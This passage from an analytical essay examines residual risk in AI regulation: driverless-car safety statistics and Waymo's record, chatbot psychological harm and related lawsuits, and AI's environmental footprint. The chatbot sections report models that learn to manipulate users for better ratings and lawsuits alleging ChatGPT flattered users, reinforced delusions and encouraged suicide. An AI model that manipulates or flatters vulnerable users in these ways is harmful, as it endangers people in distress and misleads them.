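without a single death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years. The EU has capped registrations of each driverless vehicle type at 1,500 a year, a limit it has begun to lift for cars that park themselves. If the company added 1,500 cars every year, it would still need almost three years.

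One death raises the required driving time from 30 million hours to about 47 million, even if another driver was at fault. A fleet with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 30 million hours without a death, and a fleet with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A company would therefore need cars much safer than the limit requires to have a good chance of showing within 30 million hours that they meet it.

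The UK government rejected a numerical target partly for this reason. The Department for Transport expects early British fleets to be too small to give statistically significant results, and crash figures become available only after the cars are on the road. The department also found problems in some police forces' collision data, which would make local comparisons unreliable.

Even 30 million hours of driving are weaker evidence than they seem, because the calculation assumes that the same system drives throughout. If the fleet of 1,500 cars gets new software every month, it drives about 450,000 hours on each version. A month without a death then gives an upper bound of about 67 deaths per ten million hours, far above the bound of one in the footnote. Hours driven on older versions are still useful evidence, since most of the software may not have changed. But a small change can cause a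 new failure, and no formula shows how much weight to give an older version's record.

The same applies when a company moves to a new city. A perfect record in sunny Phoenix is weak evidence about icy streets, and may be misleading where cyclists behave differently. The EU regulation makes it possible to separate some of the evidence by software version, because a car must store the version with each crash, failure or emergency manoeuvre it records.

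### Safety cases and simulation

Since road miles can't prove before launch that a self-driving vehicle is safe enough, regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company might start with the claim that its taxis pose no unreasonable risk in central Glasgow, then divide it into smaller claims about issues such as pedestrians, rain and sensor failures. It could support the claim about pedestrians at night with track tests, logs from cars with safety drivers, and 100,000 simulated crossings. A critic can then challenge a specific claim instead of arguing about whether the whole car is safe.

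UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is the best-known guide to writing a safety case for a driverless vehicle. It lists hazards and common mistakes that a company should consider. It also calls for an independent assessment of the safety case and for measurements that would show when one of its claims has turned out to be false, such as the number of near-misses with cyclists. Like ISO 14971, it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

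The new UN rules take the same approach. According to a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". This leaves a lot to the judgement of the people who read the safety cases. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

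Much of the evidence about residual risk comes from simulation. A test car may encounter a child running out from behind a van once in thousands of hours on the road, but a simulator can repeat the scene ten thousand times in an afternoon with different speeds, weather and parked cars. Engineers can also rerun the scenes whenever the software changes, which partly makes up for the reduced value, as evidence, of road miles driven with earlier versions.

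Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

This is good evidence that the system avoids some mistakes that kill people now. It can't show what new kinds of crash the system might cause, because every scene began with a human error. A simulator also represents only what its designers know to include, so it will leave out a pedestrian dressed as a traffic cone if they never thought of one. The EU regulation therefore has authorities assess whether a company's virtual tests are credible and check some of its claims with their own tests.

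Britain's draft principles add a standard closer to a driving test. They describe good behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and taking particular care around children and disabled people. The Department for Transport reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. That inference is weaker for software than for people. An examiner who watches a learner handle a roundabout can assume that she also knows not to drive into wet concrete, but software that handles roundabouts very well might still do so.

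### What Waymo's crashes show

Waymo publishes the largest detailed comparison of a driverless fleet with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and compares that with the number its own cars had, regardless of who was at fault.

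The ranges in the table include only chance variation in Waymo's own count, calculated with an exact 95% Poisson interval. They don't include uncertainty in the human estimate.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Anyone reported injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
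| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

These reductions are very large, and chance alone can't explain them. Waymo's methods have also been peer reviewed, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen et al., 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. The Department for Transport reports that the study found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo conducted this research itself, but it uses crash reports it must file with NHTSA and publishes the data so that others can check the results.

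Human crashes are harder to count than Waymo's because police never hear about many minor ones. Waymo therefore raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. If that estimate is too high for San Francisco, for example, the reported reduction there is overstated. Waymo doesn't adjust the human figures for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so the adjustment can't account for most of the difference in injury crashes between Waymo and human drivers.

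Waymo also adjusts the figures for human drivers for where in each city its cars drive, because busy streets have more crashes. It has no suitable data to adjust for the time of day. Its own figures leave out motorways, where it has driven too few miles to compare. The cities it drives in get little snow. The figures also combine many versions of the software, so they don't show how safe the newest one is.

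The percentage reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the local human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against an estimated 6.71 for human drivers, a reduction of 90%. In Los Angeles the figures were 0.86 and 2.49, a reduction of 65%. Most of the difference between the cities comes from the human benchmark, which is much higher in San Francisco. A regulator that looked only at the percentage reduction could let a company accept more injuries per mile in a city because human drivers there crash more often.

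Waymo compares itself with average drivers, so its figures don't directly show whether it meets the standard in British law, which is based on careful and competent drivers. The crash rate of careful, sober and attentive drivers is difficult to calculate because there are no good records of how many miles they drive. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as average drivers, which is a guess, Waymo's rate would still be an encouraging 64% or so lower than theirs.

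The figures also don't prove that Waymo meets the EU's suggested limit on deaths. At an average of 15 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles would take about 18 million hours, well short of the 30 million needed even if nobody had died. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and includes them with serious injuries.

### Do fewer injuries make the rest acceptable?

The case for accepting the remaining crashes is strong. Average human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries than Waymo's cars did over the same distance. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study, which found that releasing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Anyone who wants to keep driverless cars off the road until they are perfect has to justify the extra injuries in the meantime.

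Cheap driverless taxis might encourage people to travel more, which would add crashes. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, injury crashes would rise only if more than five and a half Waymo miles replaced each human-driven mile. Waymo's reply to this concern, that driving would have to increase by more than 80% to cancel out the benefit, understates the increase needed.

A lower total number of injuries can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. In a hypothetical city, crashes injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. Driverless cars reduce the number of injured occupants to 20 but raise the number of injured pedestrians to 30. The total falls by half, so the cars would pass the EU's test of overall risk, but they would shift risk from passengers to people who can't afford a taxi. The British draft principles deal with this better, because they call for vehicles to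 avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The EU regulation forbids a car to put its occupants' lives ahead of those of people outside, but that rule governs how the car behaves in an emergency and doesn't limit the injuries to each group.

Waymo's record shows no sign of such a transfer. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80%. But its published figures don't count children or wheelchair users separately, so a problem that affected only them could go unnoticed.

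Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo has 48% fewer of these collisions than expected, compared with 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at junctions. The figures don't show which vehicle ran into which. If, for example, other drivers are hitting Waymo's cars because the cars brake unexpectedly, Waymo may be able to prevent some of those injuries by changing how its cars brake.

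Self-driving vehicles can make some mistakes that a human driver would almost never make. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over after a crash is normally a safeguard, but here it made her injuries worse.

There are two good reasons to take these failures more seriously than their number alone would justify, even though the victims suffer no more than people injured by drunk drivers. The failures are often easy to fix once engineers know about them, and a good overall safety record doesn't justify leaving them unfixed. They can also happen again in every car that runs the same software, so a single fault can endanger people in several cities at once, while one person's bad driving habit endangers only the people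 near that driver.

The safety record of human drivers is therefore a good minimum standard. A company whose cars cause 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers has a strong case for running them, but it still has to reduce the injuries it can reasonably prevent.

### Reopening the decision

Regulators in Europe and the United States require companies to keep collecting evidence after launch. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles' performance continuously, according to UN News (2026). EU manufacturers must report data from vehicles in service, and the British government must publish a yearly assessment of the self-driving fleet. In the United States, NHTSA sought in 2026 to renew its crash-reporting requirements for three more years, in a simplified form focused on "safety critical information". Simpler reports save companies work, but they may make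 it harder to notice a pattern in minor crashes before a serious one happens.

A pattern of traffic violations can matter more than the number of injuries, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 violations by Waymo cars, and in December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles.

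None of these incidents injured a child, so they did not add to the crash figures behind Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. A company that judged residual risk only by those figures would have had no reason to act. But the same failure kept happening where one mistake could kill a child, and the car's good record at junctions did not reduce the risk to children getting off a bus.

Before the recall, Waymo had already updated its software to prevent the violations. After that update, the Austin school district reported further violations recorded by school bus cameras, so the first fix had left a residual risk.

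## Chatbots: psychological harm to users

A company can't estimate how much psychological harm its chatbot's safeguards miss until it has decided which cases count as harm. Such harm is harder to establish than a car accident, where police can usually tell that a car hit someone, and when. If a man becomes convinced, over three months of conversations with a chatbot, that aircraft are following him, nobody may be able to date the injury, and his doctors may disagree about whether the chatbot caused the delusion, made it worse or had nothing to do with it.

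### Which frameworks count mental harm

The table compares six documents. They include *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a set of definitions written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Commission's guidance on the manipulative practices that the EU AI Act bans, and Japan's voluntary AI guidelines for business, which two ministries first published in 2024.

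| Document | Harm to people | Names mental harm? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Injury or damage to health | No |
| NIST framework | Harm to rights, economic opportunity, and physical or psychological safety | Yes |
| Japan's guidelines | Harm to life, body and property, with mind added separately | Yes |
| Perset and Aranda's definition of an AI incident | Injury or harm to health, and violations of rights | Yes, in a note |
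| EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations | No |
| European Commission's guidelines on manipulation | Physical, psychological, financial and economic harm | Yes |

Guide 51 doesn't exclude mental harm. Its 1999 edition referred to "physical injury", and the 2014 edition dropped the word "physical". Diagnosable depression is damage to health on any ordinary reading, but loneliness or a growing reluctance to see friends is harder to classify that way.

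NIST includes psychological safety in its list of possible harms but not in its definition of a safe system. A company that tests its chatbot only against that definition could therefore miss distress that falls short of illness. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI is more specific and lists "emotional entanglement" with an AI system as a risk. The Japanese guidelines call on businesses not to harm life, body or property, but use slightly weaker wording for people's minds and the environment, saying it is also "important" not to harm them.

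Perset and Aranda deal most usefully with harm that builds up gradually. Their definition covers a "series of events", and they explain that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. A hundred conversations could therefore count as one serious incident, even if none of them looked alarming on its own.

The EU definition does not mention mental health, but the narrow scope of the reporting duty is a more basic limit. As the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, Article 73 of the AI Act requires incident reports from providers of high-risk systems, and most chatbots are not in that tier. A death that followed months of conversations with an ordinary chatbot might therefore not be reportable under Article 73, even if a court read "health" broadly. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

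### The European ban on manipulation

The European Commission's guidelines discuss psychological harm at more length than the other documents. They describe it as harm to mental health and to psychological and emotional well-being that may build up over time and not be obvious at first. One example is a companion app that imitates human emotion and makes users dependent on it, which could lead them to suicidal behaviour.

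Such an app is illegal only if a company puts it on the market or uses it, the app uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, those techniques materially distort people's behaviour, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended the manipulation or the harm. A model might learn to manipulate people from its training data, for example, or because manipulation led to better ratings.

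Whether a harm is significant depends on its severity, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A harm that is minor for most adults may be unacceptable for a child. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The guidelines also allow some residual risk. The ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It also doesn't cover harm from causes that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as a depression that begins with events elsewhere in a user's life. The guidelines encourage measures such as transparency, user controls and adherence to industry standards, but don't specify how much harm may remain after a provider takes them.

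The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Together with the Act's tiers, they create a sharp divide in how chatbots are treated. A chatbot that manipulates people into significant harm is illegal, but the provider of any other chatbot usually only has to disclose that it is a machine, because Article 9's test of acceptable risk doesn't cover most chatbots.

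### ChatGPT and users in distress

The best-documented case is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress in a given week and reports how an update to the GPT-5 model changed the chatbot's responses. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society calculated from this that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Mania is a state of extreme energy, often with little sleep and grandiose ideas. The last two columns of the table show how often the model gave the response OpenAI wanted in a set of deliberately difficult conversations.

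| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People a week | Desired responses before the update | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, the weekly numbers would have risen to about 630,000, 1.35 million and 1.35 million. Adding the rows would overstate the total because some people show more than one sign. The number of people affected in a year can't be calculated from the weekly figures, because the same people or different ones might appear each week.

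Small errors in detection can also distort the estimates. Suppose that 1.2 million of 800 million users are at risk, and that a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 1.08 million people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake, so more than two in five of the people flagged would not be at risk. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

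These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In US government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports seriously considering suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are already in danger. The hazard OpenAI can control is ChatGPT responding badly to them.

OpenAI's safeguards fit the order of measures in Guide 51 fairly well. Retraining the model is a design change. Moving conversations to a safer model is a protective measure, which OpenAI had begun by the time Axios published *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Crisis-line numbers and reminders to take a break are information for users, and are probably least useful to someone who has stopped trusting other people.

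### Why a test failure rate is not a rate of harm

After the update, the model still fell short in 9% of the difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce a bad response, so the 9% rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million suicidal people who use ChatGPT each week it fails. Its engineers want a test that the model sometimes fails because they couldn't use one it always passes to tell whether the next version is better.

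The true number depends on how many real conversations are as hard as the tests. Suppose that 1% are, that the model fails 9% of those, and that it fails one in 1,000 of the rest:

1% × 9% + 99% × 0.1% = 0.19%

If each person has one conversation, that is about 2,300 people a week. If 20% of conversations were as hard as the tests, it would be about 22,600. These inputs are invented, but they show that the number of people can vary tenfold while the test score stays the same.

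OpenAI also measured real traffic, which is more informative. It estimates that the update reduced undesired responses by 65% for suicide and self-harm and for other mental health emergencies, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. However, it gives the reductions without the underlying rates, so an outsider can tell that the safeguard works but not how much risk remains. If the model used to respond badly to 10% of suicidal users, a 65% reduction leaves 3.5%, or 42,000 people a week, compared with 4,200 if it used to respond badly to 1%.

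Clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and GPT-4o, an older one, and found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses. This is good evidence of progress from people outside OpenAI's engineering teams, although the company recruited them. The clinicians agreed with each other about whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Whether a reply to a frightened user is safe is a matter of judgment, and two good psychiatrists can disagree about it.

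OpenAI's figures describe how often a safeguard fails, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people are harmed as a result. The failure rate can't be used as that estimate, because many people will ignore a clumsy reply, and a reply that meets every guideline may still leave someone in danger.

OpenAI sets the desired behaviour, measures the model against it and decides whether the result is good enough, much as an organisation sets its own risk tolerance under the NIST framework. It doesn't say what score a model would need before release, but it has committed to testing future models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, alongside its existing tests for suicide and self-harm.

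### What studies of users have found

Chatbots can help people. In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, or a waiting list. Among participants with depression who used Therabot, symptoms fell by 51% on average, much more than on the waiting list. But Therabot's developers had trained it on therapeutic conversations, and staff monitored what it wrote and contacted participants when safety concerns arose. The result is encouraging for supervised treatment but is weak evidence about general chatbots that people use without supervision.

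Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI studied ChatGPT in 2025. They assigned 981 adults to use it for four weeks by text or voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Voice seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. In all groups, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomised the kind of conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

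Surveys have the same difficulty. In January 2026 Roy Perlis and colleagues reported that among 20,847 American adults, daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. The association is modest, and depressed people may simply use AI more. In a smaller survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Auren Liu, Pat Pataranutaporn and Pattie Maes found that time spent with the chatbot did not by itself predict loneliness, but personality, the size of a person's social network and signs of problematic use did.

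Taken together, these studies make it unlikely that chatbots do large psychological damage to the average user within a month. They can't rule out rare, severe harm. Suppose that six people in 1,000 would have a psychiatric emergency in a given year, and that using a chatbot raises this by a tenth, to 6.6 in 1,000. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs

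n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/d² = 16 × 0.006 × 0.994/0.0006² ≈ 265,000

people in each group, where p is the original risk and d is the increase. No trial of chatbots has come anywhere near that size. Yet among 100 million users, the same increase would mean 60,000 more emergencies a year.

### Why the usual method struggles

The usual cycle of estimating a risk, reducing it and estimating it again works best when harm follows soon after a failure. A chatbot's worst effects may come from hundreds of replies that are each only slightly too agreeable. If 99% of replies are fine and failures are independent, a conversation of 100 replies has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no bad one. Real failures probably cluster, because once a model has gone along with a delusion, that exchange is part of the input for its next reply. OpenAI has built tests from long conversations for this reason and estimates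 that its latest models stay over 95% reliable in them. Such tests still won't capture a dependence that develops over a year.

Causation is often disputed even after a death. A person who confides in a chatbot about suicide may have been ill for years, and their family can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. Investigators can read the conversations, a record that most other influences on a person's life don't leave, but a transcript doesn't show how much difference the chatbot made. The OECD's explainer *Name it to tame it* makes the general point that psychological harms may be less tangible and harder to quantify than physical ones.

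Average risk across all users can obscure the risk to the most vulnerable. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and MIT analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small group of users accounted for a large share of the most emotional ones. Setting a separate criterion for each vulnerable group is harder for chatbots than for the brain-scan software that works worse for younger patients, because a hospital knows how old its patients are, whereas OpenAI usually doesn't know which of its users have bipolar disorder. One user with the disorder sued the company in 2026, reportedly in the first complaint to focus on disabled users (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*).

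The same feature can also help some users and harm others. For example, a chatbot might remember what its users tell it and ask about it the next day. A widower who talks to it every evening might sleep better and start phoning his daughter again, while a student might find it so much easier to talk to than her friends that she stops answering their messages. Removing the memory would protect the student but take something valuable from the widower. The company could keep the feature and watch for signs of social withdrawal, but it would then have to read intimate conversations more closely, and it might insult the widower by suggesting that he make friends.

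These difficulties don't justify failing to set a criterion. A company can't calculate how many people its chatbot drives into psychosis, and doctors would disagree about how much harm its dangerous replies did. But it can decide in advance what rate of dangerous replies in real conversations would make it withdraw a model, and publish both that limit and the measured rate.

### Companion chatbot laws

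Some American states have started to legislate. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion" chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT arguably fits the definition of a companion chatbot.

An operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material out of the conversation, and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured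 by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous year. That number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress, that detection has improved, or that the chatbot now refers users who are not in danger, such as people writing fiction. Operators don't have to estimate how many people in danger the chatbot failed to refer, which is the figure that would describe the residual risk.

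New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It also requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and the state's attorney general enforces it. Neither state sets a failure rate above which an operator must withdraw its product.

### Lawsuits and regulators

Much of the pressure on companies comes from lawsuits filed after an alleged harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death, and argued that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

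That defence would be weak under the product-safety standards, which require a manufacturer to plan for predictable misuse. It is highly predictable that a distressed teenager will try to get round a chatbot's restrictions. The case also shows a problem with judging a safeguard by the number of referrals it makes, since by OpenAI's own account the safeguard operated repeatedly, and the boy still died. A court applying negligence or product liability law may weigh these points differently.

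In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. The cases concern GPT-4o, according to *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, a notice from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families.

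More suits have followed. Tech Observer reports that Paul Hebert, who sued in May, alleges months of psychological harm and says OpenAI never responded to four warnings about suicide. If he is right about the warnings, the company's monitoring failed as much as its model did. A Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's death, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, also sued.

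These are allegations. *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (KQED, 1 December 2026) describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Settlements may keep courts from answering this main legal question. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle several families' claims, including that of Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had died.

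Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly in what it told parents. They cite safeguards that are easy to bypass, insufficient testing before release, and models that flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them engaged.

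A state that argues this way may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can focus on the gap between what the company knew about the residual risk and what it told the public. Disclosure therefore matters much more than under the NIST framework, where a company breaks no rule by keeping its residual risks to itself. The argument could also discourage companies from being candid, because publishing figures on users in distress gives their opponents evidence. OpenAI published its figures two months after the Raines sued, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to measure how many of their users are in distress.

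Federal regulators can require companies to hand over what they have measured. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and monitor them after release. The FTC was using its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law.

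## Energy, water and emissions: environmental harm

Even if a chatbot never harms its users, every reply uses electricity, and often water to cool the computers. If the electricity comes from coal or gas, the reply also adds a little carbon dioxide to the air. This happens when the system works as intended. Risk combines probability with severity, and the probability of a data centre's emissions is 1, so safeguards that make accidents less likely don't reduce them. To reduce them, the operator has to use less electricity or get it from a cleaner source.

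The harm also builds up from amounts that are too small to matter on their own. Suppose the brain-scan software uses one watt-hour per scan. A hospital's 100,000 scans would then take 100 kilowatt-hours a year, less than many household fridges. Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger (2023) point out in *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act* that environmental risks often come from seemingly harmless applications that people use on a very large scale. A company that judges one system at a time could reasonably accept every one of them, and their combined energy use could still be far too high. Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem by setting an overall limit and dividing it among the possible failures. Nobody has set an overall limit on AI's energy use that could be divided in this way.

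Some environmental harm does fit the usual method, such as a diesel leak from a backup generator. Gailhofer and colleagues also describe indirect harm, such as when farming software leads to overuse of nitrogen fertiliser or driverless cars circle the block while their owners shop. A provider can test for these failures before launch, much as it tests for missed bleeds.

### What NIST and ISO ask for

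NIST counts the environment and the planet among the things that AI can harm, but its list of outcomes doesn't include them consistently. In MAP 1.1, NIST asks organisations to consider effects on "the planet", but MAP 5, on describing a system's impacts, includes society but not the planet. In MEASURE 2.12, NIST calls for organisations to assess and document the environmental impact of "AI model training and management activities".

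MEASURE 2.12, the environmental outcome, is weaker than MEASURE 2.6, the safety outcome. Under MEASURE 2.6, an organisation compares its residual risk with its tolerance. MEASURE 2.12 only calls for a record, so a company that documented a doubling of its emissions would meet it. NIST's Playbook goes further, suggesting that organisations set acceptable levels of resource use and greenhouse gas emissions and decide what to do if they exceed them. That would be an acceptance criterion, though the organisation chooses the level and can ignore the suggestion.

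The Playbook also warns of rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads to greater use. If a new model needs half the energy per reply but people ask it for three times as many replies, total consumption rises by 50%.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) instructs NIST to remove references to climate change. If NIST read this literally, very little would change here, because MEASURE 2.12 doesn't mention climate change and the Playbook's guidance on it uses the phrase only in the title of a recommended publication. If NIST read it more broadly, it would also remove references to greenhouse gas emissions but keep those to energy and water. A company could then follow the guidance by recording how much electricity it used, without recording whether the power came from a coal plant or a wind farm.

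ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) requires an organisation to determine whether climate change is "a relevant issue", meaning one that affects the organisation's ability to achieve what it wants from its AI management system. A company could meet this requirement by considering whether a flood might close its data centre, without considering its own emissions. Those emissions should come up in the standard's separate impact assessment. *ISO 42001 societal impacts of AI systems* (Thamer James, 2025) includes effects on natural resources and carbon emissions among the societal effects to consider. The standard sets no limit on these effects, as with other impacts.

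The most detailed document is ISO/IEC TR 20226, a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems (ISO, 2025). It covers hardware from mining to disposal and lists ways to measure energy, water, carbon and waste, along with ways to reduce them, such as running flexible jobs when the grid is cleaner. A technical report doesn't set requirements, and the abstract describes the measures only as "potential metrics".

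Several of those metrics are ratios, which can improve while the harm grows. Power usage effectiveness, for instance, is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. Suppose a site's computers use 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year and its ratio is 1.5, so the total is 150 GWh. If the owner doubles the number of computers and installs better cooling that improves the ratio to 1.2, the site will use 240 GWh a year, 60% more than before.

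### What the European Parliament wanted

The EU came close to requiring companies to judge whether the environmental risk from their AI systems was acceptable. In June 2023 the European Parliament (2023) voted to add the environment to the risks that providers must assess under Article 9. The rule on residual risk applied to everything in that assessment, so a provider would have had to judge the remaining environmental risk acceptable and explain its reasoning to the deployer. After negotiations, the European Parliament (2024) adopted a text that replaced those amendments.

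| | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered by Article 9 | Health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| High-risk systems | Must be able to record energy use, and to measure or calculate environmental impact, throughout their life | Provider documents the computing resources used in development |
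| General-purpose models (called "foundation models" in 2023) | Must be able to measure energy and resource use, and be designed to reduce it | Provider documents known or estimated energy consumption |
| Deployer's impact assessment | Includes harm to the environment | Covers fundamental rights only |

Article 9 arguably still covers the environment indirectly. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the final text, the Act's purpose includes protecting fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". One of the Act's explanatory but non-binding recitals also describes a high level of environmental protection as a fundamental right. A provider could therefore conclude that it has to assess environmental harm as a risk to rights.

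The argument is probably too weak to rely on. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights directs the EU to build environmental protection into its policies, but it doesn't give individuals a right they can enforce against a software company. Parliament also asked for an explicit mention of the environment and didn't get it. The opening recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describe its aims as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, without mentioning the environment.

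The EU AI Act addresses environmental harm mostly through documentation duties and voluntary measures. It calls for standards on "reducing the high-risk AI system's consumption of energy", as quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), and for voluntary codes of conduct on sustainability. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) notes that the EU could add binding environmental requirements in a later revision. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (Le Goff, 2026) criticises the documentation duties for focusing on development and largely neglecting the energy a system consumes in use, which is often a large part of the total.

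A deployer may also have trouble getting the figures. *VERA* (2026), which describes a tool for checking language models against the Act, notes that an organisation using a downloaded model may be unable to find out how much energy its training took. The tool therefore measures the electricity used in its own tests, which is a very small part of the total.

The Act's duty to report serious harm to the environment doesn't fill the gap, because it applies to incidents. If AI software controlling a town's water supply released chlorine into a river and killed the fish, the provider might have to report it. A data centre's ordinary emissions over ten years could do more damage without counting as an incident.

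### From one prompt to the national grid

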